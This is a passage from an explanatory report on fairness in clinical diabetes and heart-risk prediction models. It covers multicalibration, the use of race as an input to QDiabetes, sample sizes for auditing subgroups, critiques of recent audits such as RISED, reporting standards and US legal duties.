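The method repeats the corrections because each one can move people into another band or make predictions wrong for a group where they were already right. The next example uses multiaccuracy, a simpler version that corrects each group's average prediction and ignores the bands. The model starts by predicting 10% for everyone, and the list has only two groups, Hispanic adults and uninsured adults, each with an observed rate of 15%.

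| | People | Observed rate | After correcting Hispanic adults | After correcting uninsured adults | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, uninsured | 1,000 | 18% | 15% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| Hispanic, insured | 1,000 | 12% | 15% | 15% | 13.3% |
| Other, uninsured | 1,000 | 12% | 10% | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Other, insured | 7,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The second correction raises the Hispanic average to 16.25%, so the algorithm has to lower it again. Both groups on the list eventually have the right average, but the model still underestimates risk for people who belong to both. To fix that, developers have to add uninsured Hispanic adults to the list as a separate group.

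The process always stops, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true risks. If n people have an average error of d, adding d to each prediction lowers the sum of squared errors by

2d × nd − nd² = nd²

Each sizeable correction lowers the sum of squared errors, which cannot fall below zero, so the number of such corrections is limited. Because the corrections lower this sum, a multicalibrated model is about as accurate as the original or better, measured by squared error. Equalising error rates does not guarantee this.

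The main drawback is the amount of data required. The paper's bound on the sample size scales with the acceptable error to the power of −5.5 and the share of people in the smallest group to the power of −1.5. Halving the acceptable error would multiply the bound by about 45, and halving the smallest group would multiply it by nearly 3. Adding more groups of the same size increases it much less. The bound is a worst case, but *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that such methods typically need data from tens or even hundreds of thousands of people to guarantee anything. Repeated checks on one dataset also tend to pick up chance patterns, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use techniques from privacy research to limit how much the algorithm learns from each check.

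#### Tests on clinical scores

In the largest clinical test, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) used Israeli health records to examine the 2013 heart disease equations in 1,021,041 patients and a bone fracture score in 1,116,324. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups. An adapted version of the algorithm cut the variance of the groups' calibration errors by 98.8% for heart disease and 94.3% for fractures. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical spread of the errors fell by about 89% and 76%.

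*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* reports that each group had at least 5,000 people and that the test patients came from the same health system as the patients whose data were used for the corrections. A hospital with a few hundred Pacific Islander patients could not expect the same result.

Some evidence suggests that the gains persist when the population changes. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) corrected models in one population and tested them in others that differed in place and time or in migration history. On average, the groups' calibration error was 72% lower than without the correction. They used the simpler kind of correction, which is based only on averages.

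Results were more modest with smaller groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) predicted which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit. At the first hospital, with 160,016 visits, multicalibration by race and gender separately reduced the average calibration error in the combined groups, such as Asian women, from 0.083 to 0.074. Including the combined groups in the multicalibration reduced it to 0.065. At the children's hospital, with 22,222 visits, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.086 with the first method and 0.080 with the second. The AUC barely changed.

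The remaining errors are several times the 0.01 that the researchers set as acceptable during the correction. They checked the models on new visits, and their list included groups as small as 0.1% of the sample, so some of the corrections were probably fitted to random variation. A developer should also check whether the model needs correcting. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that correction generally helped, but that one uncorrected model already had so little error that there was little to improve.

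### Ethnicity and deprivation in QDiabetes

A model that lacks an important input can be right on average but wrong for many individuals. QDiabetes, which England's National Health Service uses to decide who needs a blood test, includes both ethnicity and how deprived a person's area is. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2017), in *Development and validation of QDiabetes-2018 risk prediction algorithm*, fitted it to the records of 8.2 million adults aged 25 to 84 and tested it on 2.6 million patients from other medical practices.

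The score predicts a diabetes diagnosis within ten years. One version needs no blood test, one adds fasting glucose and one adds HbA1c. The effect of ethnicity is a hazard ratio, which is the rate of new diagnoses in a group divided by the rate among White people with the same age, weight and other risk factors. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts the ratio into a risk using 1 − (1 − 0.02)^ratio.

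| | Women, no blood test | Women, with HbA1c | Men, no blood test | Risk for a woman who would have 2% if she were White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi | 6.07 | 3.30 | 5.33 | 11.5% |
| Pakistani | 3.83 | 2.19 | 3.63 | 7.4% |
| Indian | 2.91 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 5.7% |
| Chinese | 2.41 | 1.77 | 1.99 | 4.8% |
| Caribbean | 1.52 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 3.0% |
| Black African | 1.33 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 2.7% |

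English guidance treats a ten-year risk of 5.6% or more as high, so the Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Indian women in the last column would qualify for a blood test. A score without ethnicity would probably miss many women like them. Deprivation has a smaller effect. Living in an area five points higher on the Townsend deprivation scale raises the diabetes rate by 21% for women and 14% for men.

The ratios shrink when the score includes HbA1c, and for Black African women the difference disappears. Ethnicity therefore partly stands in for unmeasured blood glucose. The results with HbA1c are less certain because only 6% of patients had an HbA1c result on record and the researchers estimated the rest statistically.

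#### Accuracy by group

For women, the version without a blood test had an overall C-statistic of 0.834. The lowest figure for any ethnic group was 0.776, for Bangladeshi women. The score gives them a separate hazard ratio, but like ARIC's race input, this cannot improve how it ranks them against each other. The highest figure was 0.912, for Chinese women with the fasting glucose version, which relies mostly on estimated glucose results. That version's overall C-statistic for women was 0.889 when the researchers filled in missing glucose values, but 0.836 among women whose glucose was on record.

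Calibration by ethnic group is the most important evidence here, but the article describes it only as variable and leaves the figures to a supplement. In the whole test population, the score without a blood test underestimated risk by 14% for women (3.62% predicted, 4.21% observed) and 11% for men (4.97% predicted, 5.56% observed).

QDiabetes counts anyone without a recorded ethnicity as White, and 27.5% of the patients whose data were used to develop it had none recorded. If these patients had the same ethnic mix as the others, about 400,000 people from minority groups were counted as White, which would make the risk ratios comparing minority groups with White people somewhat too small. A Bangladeshi woman whose GP practice never recorded her ethnicity could also get a score of 2% when her risk is 11.5%.

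Differences in testing have the opposite effect. Every minority group except Chinese patients had more glucose tests than the White group, and more testing leads to more diagnoses, so part of the higher recorded rate may reflect closer attention from doctors. This is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference, but it could explain a good part of the smaller ones.

The study also left out the 0.3% of patients who had no deprivation score, typically because they were homeless or had moved to a new building. The risk score's accuracy for homeless people is therefore unknown.

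### Race as an input

The argument for including race is strongest when risk differs greatly between groups and nothing else in the model accounts for the difference, as with South Asian adults in England. In US diabetes screening, adding race produced only a small average gain, although it changed the advice for about one in six Asian adults.

Including race in a model can also make up for poorer data. Madhusoodanan's *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes an example from colorectal cancer. Researchers led by Anna Zink studied 77,836 adults, about two-thirds of them Black. Black participants reported a family history of cancer less often and were more likely not to know their family history, yet they developed cancer more often. A model that included race predicted their risk better than one without it and flagged more of them as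 high-risk.

Adding race to a diabetes model can correct for unknown family history, but it can also overestimate risk for people who know theirs. Suppose that in each of two groups, 20% of people have a parent with diabetes and a 12% risk of developing it themselves, while everyone else has a 6% risk. In one group, half of those with an affected parent do not know it. People in that group who report no family history then have an average risk of 6.7%, but a model that relies on their answer would estimate 6%. Adding race would let the model raise that estimate by a ninth. If it raised everyone's estimate in the group by the same proportion, however, people who know that a parent had diabetes would get 13.3% instead of their true 12%. Zink notes in the article that a patient who is certain of their family history may not need the adjustment.

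Critics object that race-based BMI cut-offs encourage doctors to treat a social category as a biological one, and the same objection applies to risk scores that use race. Anderson and colleagues warn that using race as a proxy for genetic differences can build stereotypes into a model, and they cite research that found such models had led to less care for Black and Hispanic patients. Patients who learn that their ethnicity raised their score may also feel singled out. Supporters reply that the input only describes a difference in rates, which may come from poverty, discrimination or poor records. Madhusoodanan advises journalists to explain that using race in an algorithm does not imply a biological difference. The supporters are correct, but patients who see their score may not receive that explanation.

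Another objection is that racial categories are unstable. A single "Asian" category would combine Chinese women, with a ratio of 2.41, and Bangladeshi women, with 6.07. Narrower categories reduce this error, and QDiabetes can use nine of them because it has millions of records. Most US datasets are too small for that, and even QDiabetes has no separate category for people of mixed heritage.

Critics would prefer to measure the factors that race stands for. The smaller ratios with HbA1c suggest that this is better where it is possible. But adding income, insurance and food security to a US diabetes model did not remove its errors by race, and the deprivation index in the PREVENT heart equations did not close the gaps there either. The available substitutes are too crude to replace race entirely.

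The consequences of including race also depend on whether it raises or lowers a patient's estimated risk. In the older kidney equations and the first version of UTICalc, a urinary infection calculator, it made Black patients look healthier and could keep them from getting care. In diabetes scores, it usually raises minority patients' estimated risk, so more of them qualify for a cheap blood test. The case against using race is therefore weaker in diabetes screening than in those two examples.

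Before removing race from UTICalc, its developers released a 2020 version that displayed an alert when race was the deciding factor in a positive prediction, as Anderson and colleagues describe. A similar alert in a diabetes tool could prompt doctors to ask about family history or order a test regardless of the score.

### More data and separate models

If predictors work differently for a group, developers can refit the model with more data from that group or build a separate model for it. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* compared one model for all patients with separate models for Black and White patients. Among Black patients for whom the shared model predicted a five-year risk of about 28%, nearly 36% had the outcome. Among those for whom the model for Black patients predicted about 30%, about 33% had it.

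That is a clear improvement, but it does not show that a separate model was necessary. Multiplying Black patients' predicted odds by about 1.45 would have raised the shared model's 28% to 36%. A separate model is worth the extra trouble only if it ranks people better than a recalibrated shared model or predicts more accurately across the whole range of risks.

Separate models also need a lot of data. Casacchia and colleagues calculated that developing a model from 35 possible predictors required at least 1,789 patients, 446 of them with prediabetes. Undiagnosed diabetes is rarer, at about 5% of adults without a diagnosis, so finding 446 cases would take almost 9,000 people from one group. They also preferred recalibration to refitting because refitting can discard information from the original data. More data cannot make up for weak predictors. In the CARDIA study, a model fitted to Black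 participants alone had an AUC of only 0.82.

Some developers copy the minority group's cases so that they count for more in training. This helps the model find more of them, but it also inflates the predicted risks because the training sample then contains too many cases. Developers therefore need to recalibrate the predictions before use.

### Training with fairness constraints

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error. Fairness-constrained training adds a second goal, such as a small gap between groups' rates of missed cases. The choice of goal matters because a model can close a gap by getting worse for everyone.

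| | Majority cases missed | Minority cases missed | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20% | 11.5% | 10 points |
| Model 2 | 22% | 22% | 22% | 0 |

Suppose training minimises the average miss rate plus twice the gap between the groups. Model 1 scores 11.5 + 20 = 31.5 and Model 2 scores 22, so training selects Model 2, even though it misses more cases in both groups. If training instead minimises the miss rate of the worst-off group, it selects Model 1, where that rate is 20, compared with 22 for Model 2.

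For this reason, Lett and colleagues searched for models with good overall accuracy and the lowest possible miss rate in the worst-off combination of race, ethnicity and gender. At the first hospital, the average miss rate across these groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5%, or 17 fewer missed admissions per 1,000 patients who needed one. Protecting race and gender separately lowered it only to 13.2%. At the children's hospital, the rate fell from 10.8% to 10.2%.

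The method had little effect on overall performance, and the AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original at both hospitals. At the children's hospital, a measure of precision (the share of flagged patients who were admitted) fell from 0.67 to 0.64, but the loss came only at very high thresholds, where the model flagged few patients. Screening tools use low thresholds, so they would probably lose little precision. The researchers designed the method to avoid making any group worse off for the sake of equality, so their results do not show how often simpler constraints make a group worse off.

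*In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) presents a method for models that predict when an event will happen, which requires good calibration in each group during training. This method can learn from the whole training set, whereas correcting a finished model often relies on a small validation set.

The Boston results also show how much these methods depend on accurate labels. The first hospital admitted patients after 39% of White patients' visits and 14% of Black patients' visits. Age and severity of illness may explain much of that gap. But if doctors also sent home some Black patients who should have stayed, a model trained to find recorded admissions equally well in both groups would make the same mistake.

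## Auditing a screening tool for group differences

An audit of a screening tool compares its predictions and errors across the groups it will be used on. The main obstacle is usually a shortage of cases. If a group contains only 15 people with diabetes, a measured sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true sensitivity from 55% to 93%. With 300 cases, the range narrows to 75–84%. Few diabetes models published in 2025 and 2026 have results by race, and fewer have results by income or insurance. US rules prohibit discrimination through such tools and require some disclosure about them, but they set no minimum accuracy for each group.

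### The decision, the outcome and the groups

An audit starts with the decision the tool affects, because that decision determines the threshold at which accuracy matters. An auditor needs the same four facts that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, ask developers to state: who will be assessed, when the score will be calculated, which threshold triggers action and what the action is.

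An audit's outcome should be the condition the tool is meant to find. For a diabetes questionnaire, that means a blood test result in people who have never been diagnosed. Recorded diagnoses are a poor substitute because an audit that uses them shares any label bias the model has.

The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results, since anyone who tries enough combinations will find a gap. If ten groups do not differ at all and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Catch-all categories are a separate problem because a hospital can do little with a gap found in one. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study by Lucas and colleagues that compared four models of readmission after bowel cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. The models failed the fairness test only for patients whose race was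 "Other", a group that made up less than 6% of the sample and may have included people whose race was recorded wrongly.

That study used the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law. It flags a model when one group's rate of favourable predictions, divided by another's, falls outside 0.8 to 1.25. The rule is a poor fit for diabetes screening because groups differ in their risk. If 30% of a low-risk group and 60% of a high-risk group are sent for testing based on a perfectly calibrated score, the ratio is 0.5 and the model is flagged.

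### Checking predictions and errors

The next step is to calculate calibration and error rates for each group at the threshold in use. This invented audit covers 9,000 adults without a diabetes diagnosis, all of whom had a blood test. The clinic recommends this test to anyone with a predicted risk of 5% or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Cases found by the blood test | 300 (5%) | 240 (8%) |
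| Average predicted risk | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Expected-to-observed ratio (95% interval) | 1.02 (0.91–1.14) | 0.70 (0.62–0.79) |
| Cases the score flagged | 240 | 168 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% |

The score underestimates Group B's risk by about 30%, and the interval excludes 1, so chance is unlikely to explain this. The gap in sensitivity is 10 percentage points (interval about 3 to 17). The direction of the gap is also a warning, because an accurate score would normally have higher sensitivity in the group with more disease. The auditor should then repeat the calibration check among people with predicted risks close to the threshold, for example 3–8%.

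A gap in performance between groups may have a clinical explanation. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) tested three models that estimate cancer risk from chest scans, and checked whether differences in health or in the scans explained each gap. With specificity fixed at 90%, one model had lower sensitivity for Black than for White Americans, and none of the factors examined explained the difference. All three models gave more false positives for people who had not finished high school, but for one model, lung nodule size and patient age explained the difference. The researchers call the unexplained gaps unfair, which is a reasonable working conclusion, although something they did not measure could explain them.

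### How many cases a group needs

Sensitivity depends only on the people who have the disease, so the number of cases matters more than the number of participants. If a tool flags a share s of n cases, the 95% interval is roughly

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

If a tool flags 12 of 15 cases, s is 0.8 and the formula gives 80% ± 20 points, or 60–100%. The formula is unreliable for so few cases, because its range includes 100% sensitivity even though the tool missed three people. The Wilson method, which the table uses throughout, corrects for this and gives 55–93%. The table also assumes that 5% of adults without a diagnosis have diabetes.

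| Cases in the group | 95% interval for a measured sensitivity of 80% | People to test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55–93% | 300 |
| 60 | 68–88% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 75–84% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 77–82% | 20,000 |

Comparing sensitivity between two groups takes more cases than measuring it in one, because both figures are uncertain. If one group has 15 cases and the other 300, the margin of error on the gap is about 21 points either way. With 300 cases in each group it is 6 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 490 in each. Specificity is much easier to measure. A group of 300 people with 15 cases contains 285 people without diabetes, enough to measure a specificity of 60% to within 6 points. A small audit can therefore show clearly which group gets more unnecessary tests but leave it unclear which has more missed cases.

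Some developers have enough data to compare groups but do not do so. *Use of Automated Machine Learning to Detect Undiagnosed Diabetes in US Adults* reports a sensitivity of 70% from 686 undiagnosed cases in its test data. If those cases had the same racial mix as the full sample, about 254 were White, 212 Hispanic and 153 Black. The margin of error for each group's sensitivity would have been 6 to 7 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large gap. The researchers call for fairness checks across demographic groups but give no results by race or income.

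### Repeating the audit after deployment

When a clinic uses a screening tool to decide who gets a blood test, it can't tell how many cases the tool misses unless it also tests a random sample of the people the tool did not flag. Suppose a tool flags 400 of 1,000 people in a group, and their blood tests find 40 cases. The clinic also tests a random 100 of the 600 people who were not flagged and finds 2 cases, which implies 12 missed cases among all 600 and a sensitivity of 40/52, or 77%. But with only 2 cases in the sample, the number missed could be anywhere from about 4 to 42, and the sensitivity anywhere from 92% down to 49%. A single clinic will rarely get a useful estimate, so clinics that use the same tool need to pool their results.

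Questions and records also change over time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, found that the 2024 round of a large US telephone survey had dropped its core questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, so a model that needed those answers could not have been used on that round without changes. A health system that replaces its record software could similarly lose an input, and the loss would matter most for the groups in which that input predicts best.

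### A test on 1.29 million telephone interviews

The largest recent audit of a diabetes model shows that a large sample does not guarantee a sound conclusion. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained an XGBoost model on 15,685 NHANES participants from 2015–2020, using age, sex, race, BMI, smoking, physical activity and any history of heart attack or stroke. They tested it on 1,285,783 people from the 2020–2022 rounds of the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), the same telephone survey that later dropped the blood pressure question.

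| | AUC |
|---|---|
| NHANES, internal test | 0.794 |
| BRFSS, everyone | 0.717 |
| Aged 18–39 | 0.742 |
| Aged 40–59 | 0.728 |
| Aged 60 or over | 0.607 |
| Normal weight | 0.735 |
| Obese | 0.698 |

The overall drop of 0.077 is large. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo, 2026) reports a median fall of about 0.03 between internal and external results for eight models. Part of Pall and colleagues' drop probably comes from differences between the surveys. By their definitions, 25.4% of NHANES participants were physically active, against 75.8% of BRFSS respondents, and activity was the model's third most important input. The surveys also identified diabetes differently. NHANES cases were based on a blood test or a doctor's diagnosis, but BRFSS includes no blood tests, so people with undiagnosed diabetes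 counted as healthy. The external test therefore measured how well the model recognises diagnosed diabetes rather than how well it would screen.

Pall and colleagues describe the result for older people as severe bias and as hardly better than chance. The AUC is precise, with an interval of 0.604–0.610, and the model does rank older people poorly, but a low AUC does not mean that it misses their diabetes. Age was the strongest input, so the model probably gives most people over 60 a high score, and its typical error in that group would be to prompt an unnecessary blood test. Checking this would require sensitivity and specificity by age, but the study reports only the AUC for each group. American Diabetes Association guidelines recommend testing everyone from age 35 anyway, so poor ranking among people over 60 should change few decisions.

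The model's poor calibration is a more serious problem. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a case, 0 for a non-case), was 0.123. Lower is better, and giving every respondent the overall rate of 13.3% as their risk would score 0.133 × 0.867, or 0.115. The model's predicted risks were therefore less accurate than this constant prediction. A likely cause is that the researchers gave cases extra weight in training, which inflates predicted risks. They recommend recalibrating models that score above 0.15, but the constant prediction also falls below that threshold.

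The researchers did not audit the tool by race because 44.2% of respondents had no race on file. BRFSS asks everyone about race and few people decline to answer, so a gap that large may have arisen when the researchers combined the yearly files. They also filled in missing categorical values with the most common category. If they did so for race, the model treated hundreds of thousands of people of unknown race as members of one group, probably White. About 717,000 respondents had a recorded race, and results for them would have been informative if presented with a suitable warning. The NHANES data had no such gap and included 2,908 people with diabetes, so a breakdown by race would have been straightforward.

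Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The AUC was 0.723 for men (interval 0.721–0.725) and 0.712 for women (0.710–0.714). Intervals that far apart imply a p-value far below 0.001, but the paper reports 0.142 and concludes that there was no significant difference. That conclusion is fair in practical terms, because the gap is only 0.011. In the internal test, 18.5% of people were affected, so a sensitivity of 76.2% and a specificity of 69.5% imply a positive predictive value of about 36%, but the paper reports 43.8%. An auditor should redo this kind of arithmetic before relying on a developer's figures.

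### Pass, fail or inconclusive

RISED is a free software package that tests a model on several properties and gives a verdict on each. Its group test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues call Inclusivity, calculates the AUC for each race, sex, age and insurance group, then subtracts the lowest from the highest. A model fails if the entire 95% interval for this gap is above 0.05, and the verdict is "inconclusive" if the interval includes 0.05. The researchers ran RISED on models they had trained on public data, including two from the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), in which participants report diagnoses but give no blood samples.

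| Model | People in the test | Largest AUC gap (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, NHIS 2023 | 5,423 | 0.183 (0.113–0.240) | fail |
| Heart disease, NHIS 2024 | 1,950 | 0.328 (0.248–0.718) | fail |
| Diabetes, NHANES 2021–2023 | 820 | 0.075 (0.037–0.141) | inconclusive |

The heart disease result included about 14 American Indian and Alaska Native people and about 26 people of "other" race. With 7.5% of the sample affected, those groups would contain one or two cases each, so their AUCs depend almost entirely on how the model ranks one or two people. RISED's rules exclude groups of fewer than 30 from the verdict, but the headline gap of 0.328 included them. Without them, the gap was 0.221, which still fails. The minimum of 30 is too low, because 30 people would contain about two cases, and a minimum number of cases would work better.

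Subtracting the lowest AUC from the highest also exaggerates differences. Suppose a model is equally good in ten groups, and each group's AUC has a standard error of 0.03, which is typical of a group with about 70 cases. The gap would average about 0.09 by chance alone, well above the limit. The NHIS diabetes model's gap is twice that, so it probably reflects a real difference between at least some of the groups.

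Bellibatlu and colleagues link that gap to known racial disparities in diagnosis, but their scorecard does not identify the two groups that produced it. The groups may differ in age rather than race, since a model ranks people less well within a narrow age band. In the researchers' simulated data, the largest gap was 0.059, between people aged 75 or over and people of "other" race. The largest gap between racial groups was 0.031. The NHIS diabetes model therefore ranks some group less well, but someone still needs to find out which.

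Two of RISED's other tests suit diabetes screening poorly:

- The calibration test allows an average error of 10 percentage points in each group. If 11% of a group had diabetes and the model gave everyone in it a 2% risk, the group would pass.
- The threshold test counts how many people change category as the threshold moves anywhere between 10% and 90%, and a model fails if more than 10% do. The diabetes model failed, with 32.5%. But any useful model changes its advice for many people between a threshold of 10% and one of 50%, and no clinic would wait for a 50% risk before offering a blood test.

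The "inconclusive" verdict for the NHANES model is the most defensible of the three. About 49 of the 820 people were Mexican American, and with 13.1% of the sample diagnosed, only about six of them would have had diabetes. The model is of no use for screening, because it uses HbA1c as an input. Bellibatlu and colleagues rightly allow a verdict other than pass or fail, but their advice on sample size is too optimistic. They estimate that about 3,000 people per group are enough to detect a gap 0.01 above the limit. For a model like the NHIS one, that sample would leave a margin of error of about 0.04 on the gap, so tens of thousands are needed.

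### How many recent models report results by group

No published count covers audits by race, income and insurance together, but the available reviews suggest few have been done. Orozco-Romero and colleagues reviewed 47 studies from 2025 and 2026 of models that detect type 2 diabetes or predict its complications. They highlighted two studies for their diverse samples, including one that recruited 48.1% of its participants from under-represented groups, but neither reported results by ancestry. Only 11 of the 47 studies tested a model on an independent population.

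Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of prediabetes models, nine of them from 2025 or 2026, and found that most reported only overall performance. Only one study had independent external validation. Its model, which uses photographs of the retina, had an AUC of 0.746 in its own data but 0.590 and 0.523 in two other populations. A model whose performance drops that much between populations could easily perform just as unevenly across groups within one country.

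Some studies did report results by group. Jeong and colleagues gave results for White and non-White participants and by neighbourhood deprivation, Lagari and colleagues by race, and Zink and colleagues by difficulty in getting or affording care. Pedersen and colleagues compared income and education groups, but only among people who already had diabetes. The largest gap is in results by insurance status. RISED includes insurance among its groups but gives no separate result for uninsured people in the diabetes models.

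Fairness reporting was no better in other fields, according to *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which searched for prominent papers in November 2023. None of the 23 papers on heart disease models or the 22 on COVID-19 models evaluated a fairness metric. Of the heart disease papers that reported participants' race, 92% had samples with a majority from one racial group.

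### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what to report about a prediction model, including its performance in important subgroups. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods make its results untrustworthy. Both are voluntary unless a journal requires them. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that such standards specify what to disclose but don't set a minimum level of performance.

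A study can follow reporting guidelines or rate well on a bias assessment and still not test its model for group differences. Pall and colleagues say they followed TRIPOD+AI, and they do disclose the missing race data. Wang and colleagues used an earlier version of PROBAST and rated 14 of their 26 studies at low risk of bias, though few of the 26 reported subgroup results. Bias here means flaws in a study's design or analysis, so a good rating doesn't show that the model works equally well for everyone. Orozco-Romero and colleagues applied PROBAST+AI to eight studies and had serious concerns about the quality of six, partly because some relied on self-reported diabetes or dropped people with incomplete records. Dropping incomplete records also removes many people with little access to care, which can hide differences between groups.

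Wang and colleagues propose their own conditions for using a model in primary care, including testing in at least three independent populations, good calibration in the target population and acceptable performance in every relevant subgroup. They also recommend reporting whether groups have equal rates of positive results and equal error rates. Reporting these comparisons is useful, but equality should not be a condition for approval, because even an accurate score would usually fail to meet it.

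### Legal duties in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper questionnaires as well as software. Since May 1, 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

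Almost every diabetes score uses age, and most use sex, so the duty to identify tools covers even scores that leave out race. If a tool like the care-management software that predicted patients' costs used no protected characteristic as an input, the duty would not automatically cover it, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule does not require an audit by income or insurance status, because neither is a protected characteristic.

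A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left the provision on decision tools in place. Enforcement is less certain because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Most problems that an audit of a diabetes score would find are of this kind.

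The main federal rule on disclosure for health-record software, known as HTI-1, requires developers of decision-support tools to show clinicians a tool's inputs, logic and performance by subgroup, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. The requirement took effect in January 2025. It covers predictive tools supplied by the developers of federally certified software, but not a questionnaire on a public website. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider deregulation. They remain in force until a final rule removes them, so a hospital that plans to rely on a vendor's disclosures should check the current text and write the same requirements into its contract.

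### The survey that audits depend on

US audits depend on NHANES data. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the 2021–2023 round was the latest completed one with full laboratory results, so an auditor using it in late 2026 is working with blood samples more than three years old.

The round is also small. Bellibatlu and colleagues had complete data for 4,096 people. At the national rate of 4.5%, about 184 would have undiagnosed diabetes. Only about 11 of them would be Mexican American if that group's share of these cases matched its share of the test data. A higher rate of undiagnosed diabetes among Hispanic adults might raise this to about 15, which puts an audit in the top row of the sample-size table.

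Pooling survey rounds increases the sample size but brings in older data. The automated machine-learning study combined surveys from 1999 to 2020 and had 835 White, 698 Hispanic and 504 Black participants with undiagnosed diabetes, enough for a reasonably precise audit of each group. But the oldest data predate today's screening guidelines by more than 20 years, and diabetes rates and access to care have changed since. Even with pooling, the study's "other" category, which includes Asian Americans, had only 219 cases.
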